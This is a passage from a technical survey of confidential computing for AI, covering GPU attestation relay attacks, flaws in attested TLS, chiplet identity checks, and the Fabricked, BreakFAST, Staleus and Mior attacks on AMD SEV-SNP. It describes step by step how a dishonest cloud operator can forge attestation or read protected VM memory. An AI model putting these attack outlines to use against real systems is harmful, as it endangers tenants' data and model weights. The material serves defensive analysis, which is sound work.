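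*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured a much larger loss of throughput on the older H200. With Llama 3.1 8B, confidential mode cut throughput by 63 per cent when the GPU handled one request at a time and by 35 per cent when it handled 64 at once. The test used serving software from early 2025, and the result is close to the Blackwell figures for unmodified software, so a buyer comparing such figures needs to know the software version as well as the GPU.

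### Accepting a GPU in the wrong machine

Encrypted links protect data only if the CVM is connected to the GPU the tenant approved. Suppose a provider has two machines. Machine A has a genuine TDX processor and a GPU with confidential mode off. Machine B has an H100 in full confidential mode. The tenant's key server releases the decryption key to anyone who supplies a valid CPU report and a valid GPU report.

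1. The key server sends a nonce, n.
2. The provider passes n to both machines, then returns the CPU report from A and the GPU report from B.
3. The server finds n in both reports. The signatures lead back to Intel and NVIDIA, and all the measurements match.
4. The server sends the key to the CVM on A, which decrypts the weights and loads them onto A's unprotected GPU.

This is a relay attack, and the attacker needs only software control of the two machines. It fails if the approved CVM software refuses to use an unprotected GPU, but the key server has no evidence of which GPU the CVM is using.

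The remedy is to have the CVM examine its own GPU and include the result in the CPU report. A TDX report has a 64-byte field called REPORTDATA, which the CVM fills in. CENSUS notes that the field usually holds a nonce or a hash of data from the session. The CVM can fill it with:

R = H(n, P, G)

Here P is the public key for the CVM's connection to the tenant, and G is the GPU's identity, such as a hash of its certificate. The CVM must take G from the same GPU that its driver agreed on session keys with.

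The CVM on A now puts H(n, P, G_A) into its report. The provider still supplies the GPU report from B, so the key server computes H(n, P, G_B), finds that the values differ, and withholds the key. Including P stops the provider from substituting its own connection key, and including n stops it from reusing an old CPU report. The server must still check the CVM's measurements, because software written by the provider could put G_B into the hash.

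None of this helps if the CPU's attestation key has leaked. An attacker with the key can write a report without running a CVM. The report lists the approved measurements and the value H(n, P′, G_B), where P′ is the attacker's own connection key. The hash matches because the attacker knows every input, and the stolen key produces a valid signature. The TEE.fail researchers extracted a key that, according to CyberInsider, lets an attacker produce valid TDX reports without a real TEE. They combined this with a borrowed GPU report.

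*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes also requiring proof of which organisation owns the machine. A forged report from an unknown owner would then fail even with a valid signature. The method assumes that the named organisation is trustworthy and prevents physical attacks on its machines, so it doesn't help a tenant who distrusts the organisation.

### Combining the reports

Composite attestation checks the CPU and its accelerators in one procedure. Intel's Trust Authority, for example, returns both results in one signed token. The token alone does not prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine, because Intel's client collects the two sets of evidence separately and, according to the company's documentation, the GPU can be on a remote server. A tenant who needs that proof must also check a binding such as R.

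One request to Intel's service can cover up to eight GPUs, so checking 72 would take nine requests. The tenant would also have to confirm that all nine sets belonged to the same protected system.

A verified CVM and GPU can still expose data to an administrator who is allowed to log in to the CVM. Schambach and colleagues note that administrators of Kubernetes, which many clouds use to manage groups of machines, can open a command line inside a running CVM. In their design, a kernel module in the CVM obtains the GPU reports and sends them, with the CPU report, to an attestation service in a separate TEE. The module then measures the AI application, and the service gives the application the decryption key only after checking that measurement. The kernel also blocks attempts to dump the application's memory.

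### Attested TLS

The tenant also needs to know that its connection ends inside the TEE. TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys. In attested TLS, the server also supplies its attestation report, often during the handshake. Two formal studies from 2026 found different weaknesses in this approach.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) studies diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on TLS-a, a proposed internet standard in which the server sends attestation evidence in place of its usual certificate. A certificate normally identifies whose server it is, but the evidence identifies the hardware and software, so an attacker can divert a client to a different server whose evidence also passes verification. *TEE Anchor* treats this as a threat only if the other machine is open to physical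 attack, because one compromised machine could then receive traffic meant for many uncompromised ones.

The study behind CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, concerns relay attacks. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, started from a version of the protocol in which they had already fixed diversion. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of binding the evidence to a connection:

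- the client's TLS nonce
- a separate attestation nonce from the client
- an early exporter, which is a value derived from the first part of the handshake
- the server's public key
- the attestation nonce and the early exporter
- the attestation nonce and the server's public key
- the attestation nonce, the early exporter and the server's public key

All seven methods assume that only the TEE holds the server's temporary private key, and all seven failed when the attacker had it. With the key, an attacker can obtain evidence from the genuine server over one connection and present it to the client over another. The hash R in the GPU example has the same weakness because it combines a nonce with a public key, though it does prevent the provider from swapping GPUs.

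Sardar and colleagues argue that the evidence must include a secret that the client and server share only for that connection. The attacker's two connections have different secrets, so evidence from one would not match the other. TLS derives the keys for application data only after the server has sent its part of the handshake, so evidence inside the handshake cannot cover them. Sardar and colleagues therefore recommend attesting immediately after the handshake.

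Sources disagree about how easily an attacker could get the private key. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, exploitation requires physical access or an advanced side-channel or transient-execution attack. Sardar and colleagues add that poor randomness could make a key predictable without physical access. They cite AMD Zen 5 processors that returned insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, but acknowledge that this does not prove any particular attested TLS system was compromised.

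They also compare the flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with the lower scores of other attacks on confidential computing, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the field's weakest links. The comparison is less persuasive for physical attacks such as TEE.fail, which has no score. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so a missing score does not mean that the attack is mild.

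The flaw affected several products and proposals:

| System | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | Published the flaw in March and redesigned the protocol; published two further critical flaws in August |
| Privasys's TLS libraries | Retired attestation during the handshake on 4 September and moved it to afterwards |
| Test implementation of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Archived in July |
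| Proposed internet standard for attestation within TLS | Withdrawn by its authors in July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published flaws in July and August; still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Meta's Private Processing | Updated its specification; still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |

Meta's revision left the problem in place. An earlier draft published by the IETF listed Meta's system as using the client's TLS nonce. The September version lists the updated specification as using the attestation nonce and the server's public key, a combination that is also among the seven methods that failed.

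Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* responded to the finding that no existing system achieved even the weakest level of binding. Oina and Miladinovic then announced a redesign with what they call "Level 2 binding" in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*. On Sardar and colleagues' scale, level 2 ties the evidence to the keys that encrypt the handshake. The redesign is an improvement, but it does not reach level 3, which ties the evidence to the keys that encrypt application data, including a tenant's prompts and weights.

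*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TLSLatch, a system for services that cannot easily change their software. TLSLatch attests that the server's temporary contribution to the TLS key exchange came from inside the confidential virtual machine, and it holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds. The application, its certificates and its TLS library stay the same.

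## Identifying and attesting each chiplet in a package

A GPU's attestation report gives one device identity, but the GPU may contain many dies. AMD's MI300X, for example, has up to twelve logic dies and eight stacks of memory. The die that signs the report can attest to the others only if it has checked that each one is genuine, runs approved firmware, and belongs to this package.

A die can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a main die holds the root of trust, and a second die, C, has a private key and a certificate from its supplier. At each boot, the main die sends C a random challenge. C returns a signature and its firmware measurements, and the main die looks up C's key in a list of the dies it was assembled with.

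| Die in C's position | Certificate and signature | Firmware measurements | List for this package |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original C, with approved firmware | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| An imitation without a certified key | Fail | Not reliable | Fail |
| The original C, with an old, flawed firmware version | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A genuine die of the same model from a scrapped package | Pass | Pass | Fail |

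The main die could keep the list in OTP memory, as hashes of the other dies' public keys. Synopsys, which sells chip designs and design tools, offers an alternative based on physically unclonable functions (PUFs), in which the dies share keys known only within their own package. Either way, the factory has to check the suppliers' certificates before it records the dies, because the record will include any counterfeit already in the package.

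A remote tenant also needs this evidence, but the list of die identities is harder to publish than the firmware values. One file of reference values covers the approved firmware in every package, but die identities differ from package to package, so the manufacturer would have to sign a separate list for each one.

### How the wrong die gets into a package

Someone could substitute a die in transit, at a distributor or at the packaging plant. The substitute may be a clone, a copy of the design that a competitor or dishonest factory sells as the original. It may also be an overproduced die, which a factory made beyond the designer's order. *ToSHI*, by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, also lists used dies sold as new, dies with false markings, and dies that failed to meet their specification. The paper considers used dies a smaller threat because removing one from a finished package takes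 a lot of effort.

Overproduced dies are ones the factory made without the designer's approval. Testing is a poor way to find them because they may have exactly the same design as the authorised dies. A certificate can record the designer's approval, but only if the designer controls how many certificates the factory can issue.

The most serious case for a tenant is a substitute die with a hidden circuit that copies or alters data. An overproduced die might work perfectly and harm only its designer's revenue, though a die sold outside the authorised channels may also have skipped some tests.

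These problems grow when the dies come from several suppliers. A company that designs every die can set one policy for their keys, tests and debug ports, but one that buys dies often cannot inspect them properly because suppliers keep the layouts and test patterns confidential. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Cyber Threats Multiply With Commercial Chiplets*, Scott Best of the security company Rambus says that a package with eight suppliers depends on eight supply chains, each perhaps with its own way of tracing parts. A small customer may not buy enough to persuade any supplier to change. In the same article, Dana Neustadter of Synopsys adds that one compromised chiplet could end up in cars, home devices and data centres at once.

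### Three ways to check the dies

Designers can make one die responsible for checking the whole package, put a small root of trust on every die, or divide the checking among several dies.

| Arrangement | Order at boot | Added silicon | What an attacker needs to get a false die approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One root of trust for the package | The main die boots, then starts the others | One security block | Control of the main die, or just a convincing imitation if the other dies hold no secrets |
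| A root of trust on every die, reporting to a central one | Each die checks its own firmware, then the central one checks each die | A block on every die | Control of the central die, or a stolen die key |
| Shared authentication | Selected dies check one another, then jointly check the rest | At least a hashing circuit on every die | Control of enough of the selected dies, or a copied die signature |

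Erik Wood of the chip maker Infineon describes the first arrangement in the Semiconductor Engineering article. The host processor verifies its own firmware, sets the debug permissions and lifecycle state, and then boots the attached chiplets. It also installs their firmware updates. This arrangement is cheap and gives control over which firmware the host sends. But it does not verify that a genuine chiplet received the firmware, because an imitation could accept the same file.

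Lee Harrison of Siemens suggests a stronger version, with the root of trust on the base die. Each chiplet generates a new token at power-up and stays disabled until the base die accepts the token. Each chiplet then needs a circuit to generate tokens, which reduces the saving.

Williams and colleagues object to relying on a single security chiplet. That chiplet approves all the others, but it may itself be compromised if an untrusted factory made it. It also monitors only the traffic that reaches it, so it could miss malicious activity by a die elsewhere in the package. The objection matters less when all the compute dies come from one vendor, because the tenant already has to trust that vendor's root of trust.

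The second arrangement is the one that Rambus recommends in Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*. Rambus sells both the central and the smaller security blocks, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation. A boot could proceed like this:

1. The central root of trust starts from its ROM and verifies its own firmware.
2. The smaller root of trust on each die verifies and measures that die's firmware.
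3. The central root of trust challenges each die and checks its certificate, firmware version and lifecycle state against one policy for the package.
4. Approved dies agree on session keys for the links between them.
5. The central root of trust combines the measurements into a report on the whole package.

In a real boot, the dies cannot authenticate each other over a link until that link is on. Arm's *Boot Flow for RD-V3 Multi Chip Variants* describes a reference design in which each chip has a control processor that manages its power and sets up the connections between chips. Only the primary chip's control processor starts the main processor core, while those on the secondary chips wait for messages. A package that followed this order would run some link-configuration code before it could authenticate the dies at the far end. That code has to be trustworthy, so a complete attestation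 report should include a measurement of it.

Harrison warns that roots of trust use so much area and power that putting one on every die may be unrealistic unless all the dies are large. SemiAnalysis cites an engineer's estimate that Caliptra, one such root of trust, takes up well under 1 square millimetre on a 7-nanometre-class process. Twelve copies, one for each logic die in an MI300X, would take up less than 12 square millimetres, or about 1.4 per cent of the largest die printable in one exposure. That seems acceptable for a large accelerator, but a 1-square-millimetre block would fill 5 per cent of a 20-square-millimetre input/output chiplet. The manufacturer would also have to give every die its own secret and certificate.

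If each die has its own root of trust, an attacker who breaks into a minor chiplet does not necessarily gain the keys of the others. The central die remains a single point of failure, since an attacker who controls it can sign a report that lists any dies. The central die could reduce this risk by forwarding each die's signed measurements instead of a summary. A verifier could then check every supplier's signature, which a compromised central die could not forge. The compromised die might still relay answers from genuine dies in another package, so the verifier would also need the manufacturer's list of which dies belong in each package.

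### Checking signatures without revealing them

In 2025, the same three researchers published two designs for authenticating chiplets from suppliers who do not trust one another. In these designs, a "signature" is a built-in value that identifies a chiplet, often generated by a PUF, rather than a digital signature on a message. Anyone who learned this value could try to copy it into counterfeits.

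Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private inputs without showing those inputs to each other. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025), in *SAFE-SiP*, apply a form of it called a garbled circuit, which replaces the bits of the calculation with random-looking labels. It works in five steps:

1. Each supplier builds circuits for generating, masking and hashing a signature into its chiplet, and gives the integrator (the company that assembles the package) a value for comparison.
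2. After assembly, the integrator's trusted chiplet starts the check through the standard test circuits.
3. Each chiplet masks its signature, hashes the result with SHA-256 and sends out the hash.
4. The trusted chiplet compares the hash with the expected value and, if they match, saves it in OTP memory.
5. At later boots, the trusted chiplet compares each new hash with the saved one and disables any chiplet that does not match.

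In step 3, each 0 in the signature becomes r₀‖L₀ and each 1 becomes r₁‖L₁, where ‖ joins two strings, L₀ and L₁ are random labels, and r₁ is the complement of r₀. A signature of W bits grows to W × κ bits, where κ is a security parameter, so a 64-bit signature with κ = 64 becomes 4,096 bits. Hashing reduces this to 256 bits.

Tashdid and colleagues rely on new random values to stop an attacker from replaying an old answer. On later boots, however, new values would change the hash, which would then no longer match the one in OTP memory. The trusted chiplet must either reuse the old values or have some way to account for the new ones, and they do not explain which.

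SAFE-SiP still depends on the integrator's trusted chiplet. The later *AuthenTree* divides that role among several integrator chiplets, each holding only a share of the secret material. They authenticate one another, then jointly check the rest. Each session uses a new nonce. If a chiplet fails the check, a different group of integrator chiplets tests it again, over another route where possible. Failure on every route suggests that the problem is in the chiplet, while failure on only some suggests a faulty connection.

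AuthenTree saves most of its silicon by replacing the garbled circuit with an ordinary SHA-256 circuit, but the paper does not settle how the integrator chiplets can then check a signature without exposing it. Checking a hash of the signature and a new nonce requires calculating the expected hash. If each integrator chiplet holds only a share of the signature, the chiplets must either reassemble it, which exposes it, or compute the hash jointly from their shares. A garbled circuit could do the joint computation, but a plain hashing circuit on each die cannot do it alone.

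The researchers tested both designs on models of the same five open-source circuits: four general-purpose processors and NVDLA, an AI accelerator from NVIDIA. They used software that converts a circuit description into logic gates for a 14-nanometre process.

| Result | SAFE-SiP | AuthenTree |
|---|---|---|
| Added area | 1.15–7.92%, average 3.05% | 0.48–2.02%, average 0.97% |
| Added power | 2.11–34.08% | 0.13–1.83% |
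| Clock cycles per authentication | 96–192 | 96 |
| Final decision | One trusted chiplet | A group of integrator chiplets |

The 3.05 per cent average for SAFE-SiP combines tests with κ = 32 and κ = 64. At κ = 64, the stronger setting, the average is 3.76 per cent. The highest area and power figures for both designs come from CVA6, the smallest processor, because a security circuit of roughly fixed size takes up a larger share of a smaller processor.

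*AuthenTree* reports nearly a fourteenfold reduction in area from SAFE-SiP, but the two papers measure area on different scales. Each of the five circuits is about 3.7 times as large in the SAFE-SiP paper as in AuthenTree's. Relative to circuit size, AuthenTree adds about a quarter as much area as SAFE-SiP at κ = 64, so the improvement is closer to fourfold.

AuthenTree reports an authentication time of under 1 microsecond. At 1 gigahertz, 96 cycles take 0.096 microseconds, but that covers only the hashing, not sending data across a package. Sending a 256-bit hash through a test port one bit at a time would take another 256 cycles. SAFE-SiP's circuit was designed to run at 100 megahertz, where 192 cycles take 1.92 microseconds. These differences hardly matter for a check that runs once per boot.

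The results are therefore estimates for individual circuits. AuthenTree also used tools for prototyping on reprogrammable chips, but neither paper reports a test on a manufactured multi-chiplet package.

Ordinary public-key cryptography can already prove a die's identity without revealing its private key, so the advantage of these designs is largely that they need less circuitry. *AuthenTree* reports using 1,740 logic blocks on a reprogrammable chip, compared with 76,999 for an earlier design that uses two algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. That is a large saving for a small chiplet, but public-key authentication may add little circuitry to a large AI die that already has a root of trust. It also produces evidence that an outside verifier can check, whereas AuthenTree produces a decision inside the package that some die would still have to sign for a remote tenant.

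### Genuine dies that misbehave

A correct identity shows where a die came from but does not show what all its circuits do. If a factory adds a malicious circuit but leaves the signature circuit unchanged, the die will pass SAFE-SiP's check. Tashdid and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to provenance. *AuthenTree* likewise leaves hidden malicious circuits to separate testing.

Such testing is difficult. Vashistha and colleagues note that a logic test must trigger a malicious circuit to reveal it, and an attacker can choose a rare trigger. A buyer can also compare a die's power use or timing with that of a known good example, but a buyer who distrusts the factory may have no reliable example. Firmware measurements cannot reveal the malicious circuit because it is part of the silicon.

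A die can also be genuine but badly protected. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, another Rambus article, warns that input/output chiplets or a partner's accelerator may have weaker debug controls or firmware than the main die. An attacker who compromises one of them gains the use of its valid identity. The package therefore needs to limit what an approved die can do, for example by monitoring its traffic.

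### Standards for chiplet identity in 2026

If each supplier designs its own identity check, a package could contain roots of trust that are individually sound but incompatible with one another. Several industry groups are working on parts of this problem.

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for links between dies, developed by a consortium that includes AMD and NVIDIA. Version 2.0 added optional management features that let software discover the chiplets in a package, configure them and collect error logs. The UCIe Consortium's slide presentation *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (2024) lists a root of trust as part of the management design but states that "only access control security is defined". Access control can stop an unauthorised component from using a chiplet's test functions, but it does not prove that the chiplet is genuine. UCIe Consortium (2025) announced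 version 3.0 that August, with twice the data rate and further management features.

Arm's work on dividing responsibilities between dies includes a beta version of its Chiplet System Architecture (Arm, 2025), which sets rules on trust boundaries for different types of chiplet and security requirements for the interfaces between them. Arm checks compliance by reviewing checklists that designers complete, which is a lighter test than examining a finished chip. The Open Compute Project (2025) then received the Foundation Chiplet System Architecture, a vendor-neutral specification based on Arm's. In the same month, the organisation introduced a group on multi-vendor chiplet systems, according to GSOC Solutions' *Driving the Chiplet Revolution* (2025).

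SPDM already lets components exchange certificates and measurements, so dies could in principle use it to authenticate each other. The SPDM work planned for 2026 is instead meant to let data-centre operators and tenants install their own identity certificates on hardware. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes the specification, in which a device creates a key pair and sends a certificate request that is cryptographically tied to its existing identity and measured state. The method currently uses SPDM's vendor-defined messages, and its developers expect it to become part of SPDM 1.5. An integrator could use similar requests to enrol dies from several suppliers, but each die would need to answer SPDM messages and hold its own protected key.

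According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra can derive a DICE identity on behalf of other elements in the same chip. If a designer used this feature for firmware on a second die, Caliptra would derive the identity from its own secret on the first die. The identity could therefore record what the second die was supposed to run, but would not show that the second die was genuine. Caliptra's threat model also excludes attacks that require removing the package lid, as most ways of probing the wires between dies do.

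A second Caliptra project would distribute encryption keys from the root of trust to other hardware blocks, such as those that encrypt PCIe traffic and memory. Each key is encrypted in transit and tied to the address of the block that should receive it. CHIPS Alliance scheduled version 1.0 for October 2026. Protected key delivery would help secure a package after its dies have been authenticated, but does not replace that authentication.

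Designers who want a separate root of trust on each die can use Darjeeling, an open-source OpenTitan design that can serve either a whole system-on-chip or an individual chiplet. The main components for attesting every die are therefore becoming available, but buyers still need a common way for dies from different suppliers to present their identities and for the package to report them.

### What multi-die products disclose

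NVIDIA's attestation procedure checks a GPU as a single device, even though a Blackwell GPU joins two large dies. Some of the measurement records may cover the second die, but their names are generic, so a tenant cannot tell which ones do or whether the GPU checks that die's identity separately.

AMD's brochure for the MI455X does not give a customer enough information to check the package, let alone each die. It is unclear whether an attestation report for Apple's joined-die processors, such as the M1 Ultra, distinguishes the dies.

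A report on the package alone may be enough when one vendor designs all the logic dies. The tenant already trusts that vendor to sign the report, and the vendor can check the dies during assembly. Listing each die would mainly add evidence that nobody substituted one at the packaging plant. It would also help a tenant find out whether a fault in one batch of dies affected its GPU.

Memory is the main exception. Best describes a typical AMD package as containing AMD's own silicon plus stacks of high-bandwidth memory from other suppliers. The weights are unencrypted in this memory, so a hostile memory stack could be as damaging as a hostile compute die. A tenant with especially valuable weights should ask the vendor whether the package authenticates its memory stacks, and whether the signed report would show a failed check.

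## Securing the routing between chiplets

Even when every die in a package is genuine and runs approved firmware, a message between two of them can go to the wrong place. The interconnect between the dies uses tables to route each read and write to a memory controller or a device. Software fills in some of those tables at every boot, and a wrong entry can divert data without causing an error.

In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published four attacks that used wrong interconnect settings to break into confidential virtual machines (CVMs) on AMD's EPYC server processors. The attacks were on CPUs, but the CVM also protects a tenant's data on its way to a GPU.

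### How a memory request finds its destination

AMD joins its dies with an interconnect called Infinity Fabric. The research website XCA ("interconnect corruption attacks") describes it as two networks. The data fabric carries reads and writes between processor cores, memory controllers and devices. The control fabric provides access to the configuration registers of every component on the chip, so changes to those registers can alter how the data fabric routes a request.

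*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, USENIX Security 2026) works out the routing rules of one recent EPYC processor. The processor's data fabric has 20 entries for memory and 16 for devices, each mapping a range of addresses to a destination. Device addresses look like memory addresses but lead to hardware such as a USB controller or a graphics card. If a request for a device matches no entry, the fabric discards a write and returns all ones for a read.

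AMD cannot fix all these routes during manufacturing because motherboards differ in layout and attached devices. Two components therefore set the routes at boot. The Platform Security Processor, a small Arm core that acts as the root of trust, starts first. It sets the memory routes, protects them from later changes, and starts a CPU core. That core runs the boot firmware (the BIOS or UEFI), which sets the device routes.

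AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP, its CVM feature, treats the boot firmware as untrusted because the motherboard maker or the cloud provider controls it. The security processor keeps important data in the server's main memory, which it reads and writes over the same fabric as other components. This processor is the root of trust, but it depends on routes that the untrusted firmware helps to set.

### The table that records who owns each page

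Encrypting a CVM's memory does not stop the hypervisor from overwriting it or moving it around. SEV-SNP prevents this with AMD's Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory, or about 268 million entries for a terabyte. Each entry records the page's owner and where the page belongs in the owner's address space. When a CPU core or a device tries to use a page, the hardware checks the table and blocks any access the entry does not permit.

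The table is stored in main memory, so once it is complete, some of its entries protect the pages that hold it. Before then, the entries that should keep the hypervisor out do not exist, so the security processor needs some other protection while it writes them.

RMPocalypse, an attack that researchers at the same university disclosed in October 2025, exploited this interval. According to AMD's diagnosis, given in the server maker MiTAC Computing's *Security Center*, a race condition let a malicious hypervisor change the table while the security processor was still initialising it. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists three generations of EPYC processors as affected, from Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD released fixes that addressed who could write to the table during initialisation, but not whether the security processor's own writes arrived.

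### Fabricked: writes that never reach memory

Fabricked made those writes disappear. The attacker controls the boot firmware and the hypervisor, as a dishonest cloud operator would, and does not need to open the server. (A memory interposer can also make writes disappear, as De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, showed, but somebody has to install it.)

| Stage | Normal boot | Boot under attack |
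|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware finishes its work | It has the security processor lock the routes | It leaves the routes unlocked |
| Hypervisor turns on SEV-SNP | The routes stay as they were | The hypervisor adds a device route that covers the ownership table |
| Security processor fills in the table | The writes reach memory | The fabric discards the writes |
| Initialisation ends | The security processor reports success | The security processor reports success |
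| CVMs start | The hypervisor cannot write to the table | The hypervisor can write to the table |

The attack depends on a difference in how the fabric routes memory requests. When a CPU core requests memory, the fabric uses the memory routes, even if a device route covers the same address. When the request comes from the security processor, the fabric checks the device routes first. Schlüter and colleagues could not determine whether this difference was a hardware bug, a deliberate choice, or the result of a signal lost between two components.

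AMD had anticipated part of the danger, so its security processor maps which addresses lead to memory and which to devices, and does not put the ownership table where the two overlap. But the attacker changed the routes, and the security processor did not rebuild its map or confirm that the routes were locked. It therefore checked the table's location against an outdated map.

An attacker who controlled the ownership table could also turn on SEV-SNP's debug mode, in which the security processor will decrypt a CVM's memory for the hypervisor. Production CVMs keep this mode off. The security processor encrypts the metadata page that holds the debug setting, but only the ownership table protects that page from being overwritten. In 1,006 trials, turning on debug mode took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The CVM could not detect the failed attempts.

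The same page holds the measurement of the software the CVM started with. Schlüter and colleagues recorded the measurement of a harmless virtual machine, started a different one, and replaced its measurement with the recorded one. Every time, the security processor then signed a report that described the harmless machine.

### Why the attestation report looked normal

The attestation report showed no trace of the attack because it has no field for the routing settings that the attacker had changed. SEV-SNP measures the CVM's starting software and records the version of the security processor's firmware, which was genuine AMD firmware throughout. It does not measure the boot firmware, which the attacker had altered, because AMD's design is supposed to be safe whatever that firmware does.

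A tenant normally checks the report when the CVM starts and sends its secrets soon afterwards. The report shows whether debug mode is on, but the attacker can change the setting after the tenant has checked the report. Asking for a second report later would offer little protection, because an attacker who can rewrite the metadata could put the original value back first.

A report forged with Fabricked is worse for the tenant than one signed with a stolen key. The TEE.fail attack extracts a signing key, which the manufacturer could in principle revoke. In Fabricked, the key stays on the chip, and the genuine security processor signs a false report because it reads the measurement from memory that the attacker has changed.

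### What AMD fixed

Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw in August 2025. They tested the attack on one processor, the 16-core Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and they did not try the attack on rented cloud machines because faulty firmware could have permanently disabled them.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the fault as a missing check that the lock was on. The summary mentions only Zen 5 products, but the list of fixes also covers the two earlier generations. A tenant should go by the list, which gives the lowest firmware version to accept in an attestation report:

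| Processors | Generation | Fix sent to server makers | Minimum SEV-SNP firmware version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | Zen 3 | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D, with mitigation bit 4 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C |
| EPYC 9005 | Zen 5 | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 |

AMD published the advisory on 14 April 2026, about four months after it sent server makers the last of these fixes. The cloud operator decides when to install the fixes, and in this threat model the operator may be the attacker. To protect itself, the tenant needs an appraisal policy that rejects any machine below the minimum.

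AMD rated the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10, scoring it as a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that lets the hypervisor read a CVM's memory. A tenant who ranked updates by score alone would probably install the fix too late.

### Three variations on the same fault

The other three attacks also interfere with what the security processor reads or writes, but each uses a different setting.

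| Attack | What the attacker changes | What happens to the security processor's requests | Processors tested | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Device routes | Writes disappear | EPYC 9135 | Boot firmware and hypervisor |
| BreakFAST | Addresses of control units on the chip | Writes change the chip's own settings | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor |
| Staleus | A cache setting | Reads return old data, and later writes from a cache replace new data | EPYC 9124 and 9135 | Hypervisor |
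| Mior | Memory routing | Writes go to a graphics card, which can return them | EPYC 9135 | Boot firmware, hypervisor and a PCIe device |

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) uses the security processor as a "confused deputy", a privileged component that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. Components on AMD's chips have privilege levels from 0, the highest, to 7. The security processor has level 0, but the hypervisor's requests have level 7, so the hardware blocks many of its attempts to change control registers. The hypervisor can instead move the address of a control unit so that it overlaps with ordinary memory, then request a routine operation on that memory from the security processor. The security processor's write then goes to the control unit with full privileges.

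Giersfeld and colleagues used this to switch off the ownership checks on devices, which could then read and write CVM memory directly. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds and succeeded every time. AMD (2026) assigned it two entries in the public catalogue of flaws and described both as missing locks on registers. One has a severity of 8.5 because an attacker might use it to run code on the security processor.

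Staleus interferes with cache coherence without changing the routes. A CPU core keeps recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory, and may not write a change back to main memory for some time. When the security processor reads that data, the hardware normally checks the caches for a newer copy. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found that the hypervisor could turn off this check for the security processor by changing a setting.

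The security processor and the CPU cores can then read different values at the same address. Suppose the security processor writes 5 to an address for which a CPU core's cache holds a 3 that has not yet been written to main memory. The 5 reaches main memory, but the cache keeps its 3. When the core later writes its cache back, the 3 overwrites the 5. Schlüter and Shinde used such overwrites to forge a CVM's metadata, turn on debug mode and inject code. They also biased the random number generator of the CVM's Linux system, which could weaken any keys it made later.

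Mior, another attack on routing, sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls instead of to memory (XCA, *Mior*, 2026). The researchers used a graphics card as the device because it could return the values it had received, and they believe the security processor reads values back after writing them (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). Start-up finished without errors although part of the real ownership table remained unset.

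The attack on debug mode succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. It also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a CVM's memory. The need for a PCIe device is a small obstacle if the operator controls one of the several already in an AI server.

### The limits of fixing one setting at a time

The firmware packages that fixed Fabricked in late 2025 also fixed BreakFAST, but they did not fix Mior, which was a separate flaw. The Hacker News reports that AMD's security firmware for Mior is dated 12 August 2026 and that AMD planned to send server makers the full platform firmware in December. A machine with every update for the first two attacks could therefore have remained vulnerable to Mior for about a year.

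XCA argues that this pattern will continue because the fabric's configuration extends over dozens of components that affect one another, too many to test exhaustively or verify formally. The argument is plausible but does not rule out a more general fix. Giersfeld and colleagues recommend their narrow fixes only as a stopgap and identify three deeper causes:

- The security processor uses its highest privilege even for operations that do not need it.
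- The hypervisor can place a control unit's addresses on top of ordinary memory.
- A request that the security processor intends for memory can end at a device.

A hardware change that removed the last cause would stop Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior, since all three depend on a memory request going somewhere other than memory. It would not stop Staleus, where every request reaches the right destination. Schlüter and colleagues do not know whether AMD could make this change in existing processors or would need a new generation.

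Tenants also have trouble confirming that a machine has the fixes. On 24 September 2026, AMD removed the minimum firmware versions from its BreakFAST bulletin without explaining why in the revision note. Tenants can reasonably use the minimum versions for Fabricked instead, because the same packages fixed both flaws, but AMD no longer states that an attestation report with those versions proves the BreakFAST fix is present.

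Renting a machine with an Intel processor avoids these attacks but may not avoid the general problem. Intel also treats the boot firmware as untrusted and uses its own signed code to check the platform's configuration. Schlüter and colleagues could not study those checks because Intel does not document them. They cite a review in which Google's Project Zero looked for ways to attack Intel's TDX through malicious boot firmware and found none, but complained about the lack of specifications and source code. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) rules out the Staleus attack on Intel and Arm because they do not use a comparable security processor as their root of trust. XCA considers it an open question whether attacks like BreakFAST could work on them.

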